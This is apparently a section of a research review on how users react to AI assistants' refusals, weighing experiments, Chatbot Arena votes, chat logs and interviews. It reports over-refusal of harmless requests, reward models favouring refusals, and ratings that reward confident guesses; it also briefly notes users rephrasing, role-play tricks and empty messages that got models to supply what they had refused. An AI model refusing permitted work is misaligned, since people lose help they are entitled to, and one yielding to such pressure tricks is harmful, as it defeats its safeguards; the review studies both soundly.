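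Bystanders seem to find moderation much fairer than authors do. Participants in the three-country experiment rated the fairness of the outcome at 5.45 out of 7 on average, whereas only 24% of the Reddit authors agreed that the deletion of their post was fair. Some of this difference must come from the posts, since the experiment used clear cases of swearing and hatred, while Reddit moderators delete many posts for minor breaches.

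In the experiment, people who agreed more with the post rated its deletion only slightly less fair. Each extra point of agreement on a seven-point scale went with a fairness rating about 0.13 points lower. By that estimate, a bystander who agreed completely with the post would still have rated the deletion's fairness at about 5. Losing one's own work, or not expecting the deletion, may affect judgments of fairness more than agreeing with the post does.

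In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues examined decisions by contractors, algorithms, expert panels and juries of users. They concluded that any of these can lose legitimacy when people disagree with the outcome, as someone whose own post has been deleted is likely to do.

According to Consumer Researcher's *When Is Digital Censorship Permissible*, people are more likely to expect moderators to consider the author's intent when only close friends can see a post. A request to an AI assistant is even more private, so a person with a harmless purpose may particularly resent a refusal that ignores that purpose.

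## Controlled experiments on how people react to AI refusals

Most participants in the moderation experiments judged what happened to someone else's post. In experiments on refusals, participants at least play the role of the person who asked. *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) appears to be the first comparison of different ways to decline a request.

Researchers tested four refusal styles in two studies, one on requests beyond the assistant's technical abilities and the other on requests restricted by policy. The baseline was a direct refusal, meaning a brief denial without a reason. They called the other three styles factual, diverting and opinionated. People found the baseline significantly more frustrating, and rated it less useful, less appropriate and less relevant. They generally liked the diverting style, which is close to redirection.

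This suggests that a bare "no" is the worst way to decline, but doesn't explain why. People may prefer a diverting reply because it sounds kinder, because it gives them something they can use, or both. Rewording refusals should help if people are responding to the tone, but will do much less on its own if they are responding to the content.

### Five replies to the same question

Zheng and colleagues compared a full answer with direct refusal, explained refusal, redirection and partial compliance. Each of their 480 participants used four chatbots, which covered dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy. Participants asked each chatbot two questions, one with a harmless motive and one with a malicious motive. For "How do vaccines work?", the harmless motive was a medical student's assignment, and the malicious one was a speech falsely claiming that vaccines don't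 work.

Some participants got full answers when their motive was harmless and refusals when it was malicious, and the others got the reverse. Each participant saw each of the four refusal styles once, so the 3,840 ratings consist of 1,920 for full answers and 480 for each refusal style. OpenAI's GPT-4o had written all the replies in advance.

The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, calculated by adding the estimated effect of each style to the average for a full answer.

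| Reply | Likely to keep using the chatbot | Satisfied | Ethically appropriate | Transparent | Frustrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.96 | 5.35 | 2.30 |
| Partial compliance | 4.28 | 4.11 | 5.34 | 4.41 | 3.41 |
| Explained refusal | 3.30 | 2.84 | 4.51 | 4.25 | 4.61 |
| Redirection | 3.24 | 2.78 | 4.25 | 3.58 | 4.57 |
| Direct refusal | 2.51 | 2.07 | 3.60 | 2.72 | 5.15 |

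Direct refusal did worst on every measure. Compared with a full answer, it lowered people's stated likelihood of using the chatbot in future by 2.98 points, while redirection lowered it by 2.25, explained refusal by 2.19 and partial compliance by 1.21. Partial compliance had less than half the negative effect of direct refusal on every measure, and it was the only refusal style after which people were more likely than not to say they would keep using the chatbot.

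Comparing direct refusals with explained ones is the best guide to what wording can do, because neither gives the person any of what they asked for. Adding a reason recovered 0.79 of the 2.98 points lost in stated future use, about a quarter. It also recovered more than half of the loss in transparency and raised ratings of ethical appropriateness by 0.91 points. In the three-country experiment on deleted posts, a reason didn't make the deletion seem significantly fairer, but people there could guess the reason anyway, whereas someone whose question about vaccines is refused has no idea why.

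Redirection did no better than an explained refusal, which is surprising given how much people liked it in the earlier studies. Differences in the requests may explain this. People welcome an offer of related information when the assistant can't help, but it's a poor substitute for an answer the assistant could have given.

### Why partial compliance did so well

Partial compliance gives users more of what they asked for than the other refusal styles do, as well as sounding different. Participants also rated how far the chatbot had complied with their request, and they thought that partial compliance had given them much of what they wanted. It lowered the rating by only 1.34 points compared with a full answer, while redirection lowered it by 3.13, an explained refusal by 3.39, and a direct refusal by 4.18.

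Partial compliance seems to have done well mainly because people felt they had received an answer, rather than because it was a gentler way of withholding information. For each point of compliance that people felt they had lost, stated future use fell by 0.71 with direct refusal, 0.65 with explained refusal, 0.72 with redirection and 0.90 with partial compliance. If partial compliance were gentler, its figure should have been lower than the others. These ratios are rough because the two sets of estimates behind them come from slightly different regressions.

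The questions also favoured replying in general terms. They included "What are the benefits of a balanced diet?" and "What are some theories about alien life?", which a few general remarks can largely answer. Such remarks would be much less useful to someone who wanted a particular joke or working code.

Oddly, partial compliance scored higher for transparency (4.41) than explained refusal (4.25), although an explained refusal says what the assistant won't do and why, while partial compliance hides that anything is being held back. Participants could rate only what they saw, and a reply that never mentions a limit gives no sign of concealment. The ratings therefore don't show whether partial compliance is honest, or how trust changes when a user finds out that something was withheld, for instance by getting a full answer from another assistant.

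### What the assigned motives changed

Zheng and colleagues found that people preferred full answers whatever their assigned motive, and they call it concerning that this held even for malicious requests. The finding is less worrying than it sounds because the researchers deliberately worded every question neutrally and checked that no reply contained anything harmful. For example, a participant who was supposedly planning a speech against vaccines rated an accurate account of how vaccines work.

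For the same reason, nearly every refusal in the experiment would look like an over-refusal to anyone who read only the question. The ratings are good evidence of how people react when an innocent-looking request is refused, but much weaker evidence of how a man reacts when he asks for insulting verses about his neighbour and half expects a refusal.

The researchers also conclude that people with a malicious motive reacted more negatively to refusals than people with a harmless one, but their published estimates point the other way. The next table adds up the relevant coefficients for stated future use. Each figure is the number of points below the average for a full answer to someone with a harmless motive.

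| Reply | Harmless motive | Malicious motive |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0 | −0.33 |
| Partial compliance | −1.43 | −1.34 |
| Redirection | −2.56 | −2.29 |
| Explained refusal | −2.65 | −2.06 |
| Direct refusal | −3.47 | −2.82 |

Averaging the two columns and comparing each style with a full answer reproduces the overall effects to within rounding, so the arithmetic is correct. The mistake seems to come from reading the coefficients for the interactions between style and motive without the other coefficients. In this design, the motive and the type of reply together determine whether a participant was in the group whose malicious requests got refusals. The regression included all three variables, so it could not separate their effects, and the interaction coefficients have no meaning on their own.

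People with a harmless motive minded refusals more than people with a malicious one, especially direct refusals, which they rated 1.08 points less appropriate. Motive mattered far less than the style of the reply, and its effect was largest for the bluntest styles and almost absent for partial compliance. An assistant usually can't tell which motive a person has, and the people it has least reason to refuse react worst to a bare refusal.

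The paper's conclusion about expectations needs more caution. The strongest predictor of every rating was how well the reply matched what people expected the chatbot to share. But participants rated that match immediately after the reply, alongside questions about satisfaction and future use. Someone annoyed by a reply will probably give low ratings on all three, so the link doesn't show that managing expectations would make refusals more acceptable.

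### How far these ratings can be trusted

Participants may not have kept to their assigned motives, since people who know they aren't planning to blackmail anyone may answer as themselves. Each question also got only one prewritten reply, so participants couldn't rephrase the question, object, or explain why they were asking. Refused users are most likely to do one of these things next, and a refusal that seems infuriating on its own may matter little if the user can get an answer by adding a sentence of context.

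The rating of future use has a further weakness. Participants gave it right after each reply, and they saw only two replies from the chatbot. With so little else to judge, they were close to rating the reply a second time, and the ratings did closely track satisfaction. A drop of three points on a seven-point scale would severely damage a real service if people acted on it, but participants had no chance to leave or come back.

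### Why training may discourage partial compliance

Developers often train assistants with a reward model, software that scores possible replies so that the assistant learns to produce high-scoring ones. Zheng and colleagues gave all five types of reply to five widely used reward models and to GPT-4o acting as a judge. They used their own questions and 440 others that look harmful but have an innocent context.

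The reward models often ranked partial compliance lowest of the refusal styles, the reverse of what participants preferred. When the researchers supplied a malicious motive, several models put direct refusal first. On the innocent-looking questions, adding the motive shifted the models sharply from favouring full answers and partial compliance to favouring direct and explained refusals. The models also disagreed with each other. On the harmful-looking questions, two of them ranked the full answer first whatever the motive.

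The researchers suggest that this partly explains why assistants rarely use partial compliance. That is plausible, though they didn't test it by training an assistant with any of these reward models. They also describe the gap between reward models and users as a misalignment that developers should fix, which is harder to accept. A reward model that marks down a vague reply may be scoring it correctly, because a vague reply to a harmless question is a bad answer, and a vague reply to a harmful one misleads the user about what the assistant is doing. Developers might reasonably want to train for users' ratings, among other things, but the next experiment shows that those ratings can be a very poor guide to what an assistant should do.

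### How often an assistant refuses

In real use, people see refusals mixed in with ordinary answers. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the number of refusals matters as well as the wording. Each of the 599 American participants saw 18 everyday questions, such as whether to wash chicken before cooking it. The replies appeared letter by letter, as if the assistant were typing.

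The researchers divided the participants into five groups. One group saw no refusals, two groups saw two refusals, and the other two groups saw four. In one group of each pair, the refusals read only "I'm unable to answer that question" or "I am unable to answer that question." In the other, they added either that the assistant couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. Half of the remaining replies were true and half were false, and nobody told the participants which were which.

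Average satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 5 was as follows.

| Group | True answers | False answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 3.78 | 2.97 | – |
| Two refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| Two refusals, with a reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| Four refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| Four refusals, with a reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

Giving a reason for refusals raised satisfaction by 0.68 points, from 1.23 to 1.91, when refusals were rare. When they were frequent, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be chance. The difference between these two effects was statistically significant, which is good evidence that the reason helped less in the group that saw more refusals.

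It is less clear that frequency was the cause. The assistant had only two reasons to give, so people who saw two refusals read each reason once, and people who saw four read each twice. On second reading, "as I found conflicting information" may have sounded like a stock phrase, which would make the reason less believable. If so, an assistant with a specific reason for each refusal might keep more of the benefit. Twitter's prompt before offensive replies also lost some of its effect with repetition, and its text was the same every time.

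Frequent refusals without a reason scored no worse than rare ones, but this is weak evidence against the "reactive spiral", in which each threat to a freedom makes a person more sensitive to the next. An average of 1.23 leaves almost no room for lower scores on a scale with a minimum of 1. Nahar and colleagues also showed the replies in random order and did not examine whether people reacted worse to the fourth refusal than to the first.

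Even rare refusals with a reason scored more than a point below false answers. The researchers point out that people could tell false answers from true ones to some extent, since they rated the accuracy of false answers at about 3.1 out of 5, compared with 3.9 for true answers. But people seem to have taken a typical false answer for a so-so answer, and it's reasonable to prefer a so-so answer to none. The experiment doesn't show that people would choose an answer they knew to be false.

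If people rate a confident wrong answer 3 and an honest "I'm unable to answer" 1.2, training an assistant on their ratings will teach it to guess, as Nahar and colleagues warn. This risk is also a reason not to treat users' preference for partial compliance as proof that assistants should use it.

### Weighing frequency against phrasing

The ratings make it possible to estimate how much a whole session suffers from refusals of each kind. People who saw no refusals gave their 18 replies an average of 3.38. Satisfaction with true and false answers hardly changed from group to group, so one can assume that the remaining answers keep that average when the assistant refuses some questions. With two explained refusals, the session average should then be

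(16 × 3.38 + 2 × 1.91) / 18 = 3.22.

Nahar and colleagues observed an average of 3.21 in this group, so the assumption works well. The same calculation gives these estimates for the other groups.

| Refusals among 18 replies | Estimated average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| None | 3.38 |
| Two, with a reason | 3.22 |
| Two, no reason | 3.14 |
| Four, with a reason | 2.94 |
| Four, no reason | 2.90 |

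Giving a reason for each refusal raises average satisfaction by about 0.08 points in sessions with two refusals and by about 0.04 in sessions with four. When every refusal includes a reason, refusing twice instead of four times raises it by 0.28. People are more satisfied after two refusals without reasons than after four with reasons.

In this setting, how often the assistant refused mattered more than how it phrased the refusal. Even if a reason worked as well on all four refusals as it did on rare ones, so that each scored 1.91, the average would be 3.05, still below the 3.14 for two bare refusals. To reach 3.14, each of the four refusals would have to score about 2.3, higher than any refusal in the experiment.

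Zheng and colleagues' results are consistent with this. In their experiment, replacing a direct refusal with a full answer raised stated future use by 2.98 points, nearly four times the 0.79-point increase from adding a reason to the refusal. For rare refusals in Nahar and colleagues' experiment, the corresponding ratio for satisfaction was about three. The ratios may be close by chance, since the two experiments used different questions, scales and reasons, but in both, avoiding a refusal had a larger effect than explaining it.

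This is useful only where an assistant could safely have answered, because a developer can't raise satisfaction by helping with dangerous requests. But most assistants also refuse some harmless requests, and a team with limited time would do better to reduce those refusals than to refine their wording.

The experiment also didn't test refusals that a person might take personally, because the assistant always said it lacked information. According to Li and colleagues' account of politeness, that reason puts the fault on the assistant, while an ethics-based refusal puts it on the person who asked. Being told four times in 18 questions that one's questions are harmful could be insulting rather than just tiresome, so frequency might matter more for ethics-based refusals. Repeating a moral reason might even do more damage than leaving it out. The votes of real users provide evidence about ethics-based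 refusals, but no experiment here varied how often people received them.

### Whether a few refusals spoil the whole assistant

After the last question, participants in Nahar and colleagues' experiment said how well words such as "likable", "competent", "trustworthy" and "useful" described the assistant as a whole, and whether they intended to use it in future. The researchers averaged all 13 answers into one score because people who answered one favourably tended to answer the rest favourably too.

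This overall score did not differ significantly between the five groups. The assistant that never refused scored 0.09 points higher than the others on average, with a 95% interval from 0.10 lower to 0.28 higher. Giving reasons changed the score by 0.01. The experiment was large enough to rule out a big effect, though not a small one. A change in intention to use alone is harder to rule out, because only one of the 13 answers measured it and the researchers compared the groups only on the average of all 13.

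The timing of the questions probably explains much of the apparent contradiction between this result and that of Zheng and colleagues, who found that a single direct refusal cut stated future use by three points out of seven. Zheng and colleagues asked about future use straight after the refusal, when it was half or all of what the participant knew about that chatbot. Nahar and colleagues asked after 18 replies, at least 14 of which were answers. People may resent a refusal at the time and still judge the assistant mainly by its other replies.

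The later question is the better one for judging return use, because people normally decide whether to go back to an assistant after using it for a while. The moderation evidence is similar in one respect, since people whose Facebook comments were deleted commented less for a week or so and then largely went back to normal. But Nahar and colleagues measured a rating at the end of about 17 minutes of paid work, and the researchers picked the questions. A refusal matters more to someone who needs an answer for work tomorrow than to someone curious about watermelon seeds.

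Half of the answers from the assistant that never refused were false. People noticed this to some extent, and it may have lowered their opinion of that assistant. An assistant that refused four of 18 questions might have looked worse next to a more accurate one.

One group did hold refusals against the assistant. Participants who scored high on need for cognitive closure, a preference for definite answers over uncertainty, rated the assistant that never refused 0.41 points above the ones that did. They were also worse at telling true answers from false ones. The people most put off by refusals are therefore also the most likely to be misled if the assistant guesses instead.

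People also did not take refusals as a sign that the assistant's other answers were more reliable. They rated the accuracy of both true and false answers about the same whether or not the assistant had refused other questions, and they thought it no more confident in the answers it did give.

Giving reasons also improved how people felt about AI refusals in general, which the overall score didn't measure. At the end, the researchers asked people about statements such as "I find it frustrating when AI systems refuse to answer." Those who had seen reasons were less negative by 0.33 points on a five-point scale, and the difference was about as large after four refusals as after two. The researchers treat this result as exploratory, so it needs repeating. It suggests that explaining frequent refusals is still useful, even though reasons barely improved satisfaction with the refusals themselves.

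### Measuring reactance to a chatbot

None of these studies established that refusals cause reactance. Wester et al. and Zheng et al. measured frustration, which could just as well be disappointment, and Nahar et al. mainly measured satisfaction.

*Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) measured reactance to a chatbot, using questions from research by James Dillard and colleagues. Each of 158 participants imagined two situations in which they were about to do something unwise or antisocial, such as eating fast food despite high blood pressure or flying when they could take a train. They told the chatbot what they intended to do, and it tried to change their mind but didn't refuse them anything.

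The researchers randomly varied the chatbot's style. The direct chatbot gave orders such as "You should not use a hosepipe." The polite one made suggestions, sometimes after saying that it respected the person's choice. The third used what the researchers call verbal leakage, in which it expressed disapproval and then corrected itself. One of its replies began "Oh, watering with the hose, hmm I mean" and went on to suggest a watering can. Participants then rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 1 to 7.

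| Measure | Direct | Polite | Verbal leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Perceived threat to freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Surprise | 2.26 | 1.87 | 2.52 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |

The polite chatbot made people feel less angry and less threatened than either of the others did, and people found it more persuasive than the direct one. The analysis seems to treat each person's two sets of ratings as if they came from different people, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The differences in anger and threat are large enough to remain after correcting for this. These differences fit the wider research on reactance, in which forceful wording makes people angrier.

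The absolute ratings are more reassuring for designers than the comparison. Even for the chatbot that gave orders, average ratings of both anger and threat were well below the scale's midpoint of 4. People may not take orders from a chatbot very seriously, or they may find it hard to get angry about a hosepipe in a hypothetical scenario.

Politeness also had a drawback, because some participants called the polite messages boring or said they paid little attention to them. The chatbot that let its opinions slip was more surprising and seemed more human, but it threatened people's sense of freedom as much as the one that gave orders. This suggests that assistants should not hint at disapproval while claiming to have none. A refusal that begins "I'm sure you mean well, but" could easily have the same effect.

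The main result is hard to apply to refusals, because people were free to ignore the polite chatbot. An assistant that refuses can soften its wording, but it still withholds what the person asked for. "I respect your choice" is believable from an adviser, but it may sound empty or even sarcastic from an assistant that has just declined to carry out that choice.

Earlier work that Cox and colleagues review suggests that politeness may do less for refusals than for advice. In a study of people refusing a friend's request, words such as "could" and "should" made the refusal sound polite but didn't necessarily stop the friend from asking again. In another study, people who considered how a robot should respond to an inappropriate request generally preferred a direct, formal reply to an indirect one. Whether users keep asking is one of the most important outcomes for an assistant, so a softer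 refusal could leave both sides worse off if users like it better but read it as an invitation to try again.

Two experiments hint that reactance may explain only part of the dislike of refusals. Zheng and colleagues also asked how disturbed people were, meaning personally bothered, hurt or distressed by how the chatbot had handled the request. After a direct refusal, this averaged 3.46 out of 7, compared with 5.15 for frustration, so people felt more blocked than wronged. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, an assistant that merely said it was unable to answer, without accusing the user or forbidding anything, got satisfaction ratings close to the lowest possible. Going without an answer is evidently enough to produce such low ratings, even without reactance.

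That doesn't rule out reactance when an assistant could help but declines on moral grounds. To detect it, researchers could give some people an ethics-based refusal and others a reply that fails for a technical reason, then ask both groups to rate the statements about threatened freedom. Neither group would get an answer, so higher scores after the ethics-based refusal would suggest reactance and not just disappointment.

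## Votes, conversation logs and interviews from assistants in use

Votes on the website Chatbot Arena allow a rough comparison of moral and technical refusals. Users put their own questions to two anonymous assistants, then vote for the better reply or declare a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these contests, each with a single question.

### Votes between two replies

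Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand and used them to train software that sorted the rest. The software's labels matched the hand labels on 88% of the replies held back for testing. In an "ethical refusal", the assistant declines because the request is illegal, harmful or inappropriate, and in a "technical refusal", because it lacks the information or ability. Where the assistant raised one of these concerns but still attempted the task, the table lists the reply as an answer with a caveat.

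| Reply | Number | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Answer with an ethical caveat | 1,235 | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Answer with a technical caveat | 5,730 | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Ethical refusals had a win rate 37 percentage points lower than that of ordinary answers, and technical refusals had a win rate 21 points lower, after adjustment for the assistants involved and for the length and relevance of both replies.

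Voters seem to tolerate a moral remark when the answer follows, since answers with an ethical caveat did about as well as those with a technical one. They may judge technical refusals more kindly than ethical ones because the rival reply is often no better. If one assistant says it can't look up today's gold price and the other gives a figure, that figure may be made up. An ethical refusal is more likely to lose to a reply that does what the user asked.

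Pasch's category of ethical refusals also includes refusals that give no reason. One of the paper's examples is "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that request", in reply to a question about hacking. The votes therefore show that people dislike refusals on certain subjects, but not that they dislike moral reasons more than other reasons.

### When the penalty was smaller

Ethical refusals did somewhat better when OpenAI's moderation software flagged the request as harmful. They won 11% of those contests and lost 43%, compared with 7% and 55% for other requests. Pasch infers that people accept a refusal more readily when they can see the justification. That may be true, but a rival assistant is also more likely to refuse a harmful request, and a refusal has a better chance against another refusal. The comparison doesn't adjust for this. Differences between kinds of harmful request are even less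 certain, because the published results seem to contain a copying error. The results for sexual and violent content are identical, as are those for two categories of illegal activity.

About 70% of the requests that drew ethical refusals were not flagged. Many were light-hearted jokes or questions about cheating in video games, so a large share of these refusals were probably over-refusals.

Ethical refusals that stayed closer to the subject of the request won the vote slightly more often, by 1.6 points for each standard deviation of similarity. Longer ones won 9 points more often for each standard deviation of length. Pasch recommends giving context, reasons or alternatives instead of a stock sentence.

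The result for length supports this advice less than it appears to. Across all replies, the same increase in length went with 7.9 more points, so voters may like longer replies in general. The standard deviation also seems to come from all replies, most of which were full answers. If so, an extra sentence or two would bring much less than 9 points. Pasch also counted a reply as a refusal even if it then offered an alternative, so the longer refusals may have won because they contained something useful.

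A vote also doesn't measure whether someone trusts an assistant or would use it again. It records only which of two replies they preferred at that moment. Someone might vote for an assistant that wrote a joke over one that refused to, yet trust the second more with a question about medication. Voters didn't choose the two assistants and don't know which ones they are. A refusal also looks worse next to another reply than it would to someone with only one assistant. Many people come to the site to test assistants, so their requests may not resemble what they would ask at work.

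### Students who rephrase and students who leave

Logs from a single assistant come closer to measuring whether people return to it. For *How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 36 undergraduates at an American public university donated their complete ChatGPT histories, which contained 10,536 messages from December 2022 to January 2024.

About 7% of the annotated turns were what the researchers called "stated limitations" (32% of a broader category that covered 22% of the turns). In these, ChatGPT said that it couldn't do something, typically because it had no live information or personal experience. These were technical refusals, and some of the limits behind them have since disappeared.

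Some students easily got round ChatGPT's refusals. One asked it why it was qualified for a job in a student residence, apparently to prepare for an interview, and it replied that it had no personal qualifications. The student then asked how to answer the question and got a usable outline. Another student wanted to compare two pages of a colouring book. When ChatGPT said it couldn't see images, the student wrote "dumbass" and ended the conversation.

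The researchers compared each student's activity in one week with their number of interactions in the next. An increase of one standard deviation in stated limitations was associated with about 12 fewer interactions the following week, and the same increase in wrong or inconsistent answers was associated with about 9 fewer.

Ammari and colleagues conclude that a well-formed refusal can reduce engagement as much as a wrong answer. They argue that a student can challenge a wrong answer, and ChatGPT can then apologise and correct it. When ChatGPT states a limitation, however, it is behaving as designed, so there is nothing to correct and the student has to find a workaround alone. Apologies were associated with about 31 more interactions the next week, the largest increase for any category.

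The argument is plausible, but the numbers give it little support. Errors, complaints and apologies tend to occur in the same long sessions, so their effects are hard to separate. In one debugging conversation of 91 turns, ChatGPT apologised in 15 of them without producing a working fix, and the student gave up. The researchers acknowledge that counting apologies can't separate such a session from one in which the apology came with a correction. A heavy week of coursework could also produce many refusals and be followed by a quieter week, whatever ChatGPT said.

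The researchers also estimated hazard ratios, which seem to contradict the weekly result. Here, a hazard ratio of 0.5 would mean that a student's record was half as likely to end in a given week. The ratio was 0.03 for stated limitations and 0.01 for wrong answers, which would suggest that both greatly helped to keep students.

Ammari and colleagues explain the contradiction by saying that students who rephrase keep using ChatGPT for a long time, while students who don't rephrase use it less. A more likely explanation is that students who use ChatGPT for longer have more time to run into its limits, so long records and many refusals would be correlated even if refusals had no effect on use. The model also included 23 variables for only 36 students, far too many for reliable estimates. And because a record ends with the last message before the donation, its end doesn't show that the student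 stopped using ChatGPT.

The weekly result is therefore the more useful one, and it partly agrees with the experiment by Nahar and colleagues. Their participants were less satisfied with refusals than with false answers, though they could not challenge either.

### Why complaints rarely mention refusals

Refusals seem much less important in an analysis of what people write back to assistants. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) uses two large public collections of conversations. LMSYS comes from a site where people try out different models, and WildChat comes from a free chatbot whose users agreed to share their conversations. The researchers looked for feedback in the user's next message, such as praise, a correction or a rephrased request.

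Liu and colleagues sampled 1,000 turns with negative feedback, 1,000 with positive feedback and 1,000 at random from each of two collections, LMSYS and WildChat, and checked how many of the assistants' replies were refusals. Refusals made up about 2.5% of the replies in LMSYS and under 1% in WildChat, with little difference between the three kinds of turn. They conclude that people mostly give feedback on unsatisfactory answers and not on refusals.

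This is good evidence that refusals cause only a small part of all dissatisfaction, because they occur in one or two replies out of a hundred. But it does little to show that people don't mind being refused. Under 1% of 1,000 turns is fewer than ten refusals, too few to detect even a doubling. The software that identified feedback also found only 36% of it in the more demanding of two tests, which would make any difference between the groups harder to detect. And someone who closes the window after a refusal leaves no feedback.

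Requests that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than average. When the researchers read some of them, they found people thanking the assistant for not refusing an improper request. In LMSYS, some users praised the assistant to encourage it to go further.

### Whether people send another message

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used the same two collections to measure reactions that users don't express in feedback. Assistants' replies vary partly by chance, so the same request sometimes gets a refusal and sometimes an answer, and the method relies on this variation. For example, two people gave the model Vicuna an identical request for a violent speech by a gangster. It refused one, who left, and answered the other, who continued the conversation.

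Kireyev compared many such near-identical requests, adjusted statistically for their remaining differences, and measured whether the person sent another message after the assistant's first reply. The analysis covered only requests with at least a slight sign of risk, since assistants seldom refuse the others.

In seven of the 13 combinations of model and user group with enough data, refusals clearly reduced the chance of another message, by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The table gives some of the WildChat results.

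| Model and requests | Change in the chance of another message, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | −17.4 (−28.3 to −6.5) |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 version | −13.4 (−19.7 to −7.1) |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 version | −9.8 (−14.8 to −4.9) |
| GPT-4o, risky requests from general traffic | −7.6 (−12.6 to −2.7) |
| GPT-4o, larger sample of risky requests | −2.9 (−4.4 to −1.5) |
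| GPT-4.1 mini, larger sample of risky requests | −0.2 (−0.7 to 0.3) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, larger sample of risky requests | +8.2 (−5.9 to 22.2) |

These effects are substantial for the older models. With the November 2023 version, only about 36 to 41% of people who got an answer sent another message. But the size of the effect depends heavily on the users. The same version of GPT-4o on the same site had quite different results with two groups of users.

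People refused by a model called Koala were 21 percentage points less likely to continue the conversation than people it answered. When Kireyev compared similar requests, the gap shrank to 3 points, which could be due to chance. People who make risky requests tend to have short conversations anyway, so studies that simply compare refused users with everyone else will exaggerate how much refusals discourage people from continuing.

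The analysis measures style only by length. For the November 2023 version, the shorter half of refusals led to a drop of 16.6 points and the longer half to a drop of 9.6. This agrees with the votes on Chatbot Arena, and here users had no rival reply to compare with the refusal. However, the model may have given short and long refusals to different kinds of requests, and Kireyev says that the method doesn't separate the effect of refusing from the effect of the wording. Even if wording explained the whole gap, more than half of the drop after shorter refusals would remain.

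A further message isn't necessarily a good sign either. Kireyev used software to classify 3,046 messages that people sent after a refusal. Of those that weren't empty, 58% repeated or rephrased the request, and another 20% tried to trick or pressure the assistant into complying, for instance by giving it a character to play. Only 6.5% of messages after an answer did that. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo group, 41% of the messages after a refusal were empty. An empty message made the model respond again, often with what it had just refused to provide.

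Reactance theory predicts this persistence, but people who still want the answer would also ask again. Message counts understate how unwelcome refusals are, because a user on a fifth attempt looks as engaged as a satisfied one.

However, people who stopped writing hadn't necessarily left the service. In the three largest groups, about 80% of the closely matched pairs of conversations came from the same internet address, so one person had often received both the refusal and the answer. Some people who abandoned a conversation after a refusal had probably opened a new one and pasted the request in again. Kireyev notes that the method measures what happens within a conversation, not whether people give up the service.

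### Refusals in conversations about mental health

The stakes are higher when the user is in distress. For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 21 mental health professionals and 32 people who used assistants for mental health support, then interviewed ten of the professionals and six of the users.

The researchers divide the experience of a refusal into five stages, in which people form expectations of the assistant, write something that triggers a refusal, read its wording, may be referred to other help, and deal with the aftermath. A refusal is therefore harder to take from an assistant that has been warm for weeks. One user had come to see ChatGPT as a friend and was angry that a friend would limit what they could talk about. Another felt "kind of betrayed", despite knowing it was a machine with safety rules.

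Several refusals seem to have resulted from misunderstandings. One man said that a single drink now made him tired, unlike when he was young, and the assistant told him it couldn't give medical advice and he should see a doctor. He found this patronising and began to wonder what would happen to the information he had shared. He would have preferred the assistant to check what he meant before refusing.

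The interviews also suggest that regular users may like partial compliance less than participants did in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, where each person saw it only once. One regular user said that refusals disguised as a continuation of the conversation seem gentler to newcomers. She had learned to recognise the stock phrases, and they made her doubt the rest of what the assistant wrote. She preferred open refusals because she knew what was happening, although they had made her feel ashamed. She also liked a message from the companion app Replika, which said it was still learning to talk about the topic. That message puts the fault on the assistant, as an inability refusal does in the analysis by Li and colleagues.

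In the survey, participants rated the effects of refusals taken from news reports and Reddit posts on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, with 4 as the midpoint. The average rating was 3.49 for short-term effects (the first minutes or hours) and 4.07 for long-term effects (days, weeks or more). Overall, participants thought these refusals were slightly harmful at first and neither harmful nor helpful in the long run.

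Some of the interviews fit this pattern. The user who was angry with ChatGPT later decided it had been right to refer him for help, and noted that he lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre. Others found the referral useless because they couldn't get care, or frightening because they feared a crisis line would send the police. Professionals mostly supported referrals but warned that someone already feeling hopeless could take a refusal as proof that not even a machine wanted to help.

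The long-term ratings are predictions, however. Nobody followed up with the people in the scenarios, and only 13 of the 32 users had themselves been refused when seeking support. The scenarios were mostly bad experiences, since people seldom post about a refusal that went well. The interviews do show that the same refusal can look different a week later, which a rating taken straight after the reply can't measure.

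### Whether people come back after days or weeks

One of Tang and colleagues' interviewees switched to Google's Gemini after refusals from ChatGPT. This is about the most direct published evidence on whether people return to an assistant after a refusal. No trial appears to have randomised the style of refusals and then recorded whether people returned, and no AI company appears to have published how many users come back after being refused.

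The students' logs come closest to showing whether refusals affect later use, because they link refusals to use in the following week, but they cover 36 people and nothing was randomised. Kireyev cites a 2020 study of a bank's chatbot in which about 45% of the people who abandoned it for good did so after a single failure to make progress, and 90% after three or fewer. Those failures weren't specifically refusals. The figures also describe only the people who left, and many who stayed may have had just as many failures.

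The trials that have followed users for long enough tested things other than refusals. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned 183 people to a companion chatbot or to word games and surveyed them again four weeks after the study ended. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) reports a three-week trial on a live chat service, with about 6,700 users in each group. Retraining the assistant raised the share of people who returned within a week by 2.6 percentage points but didn't change the time they spent in conversation. The retraining affected replies in general, so the result isn't evidence about refusals, but it shows that changing how an assistant replies can affect whether people return.

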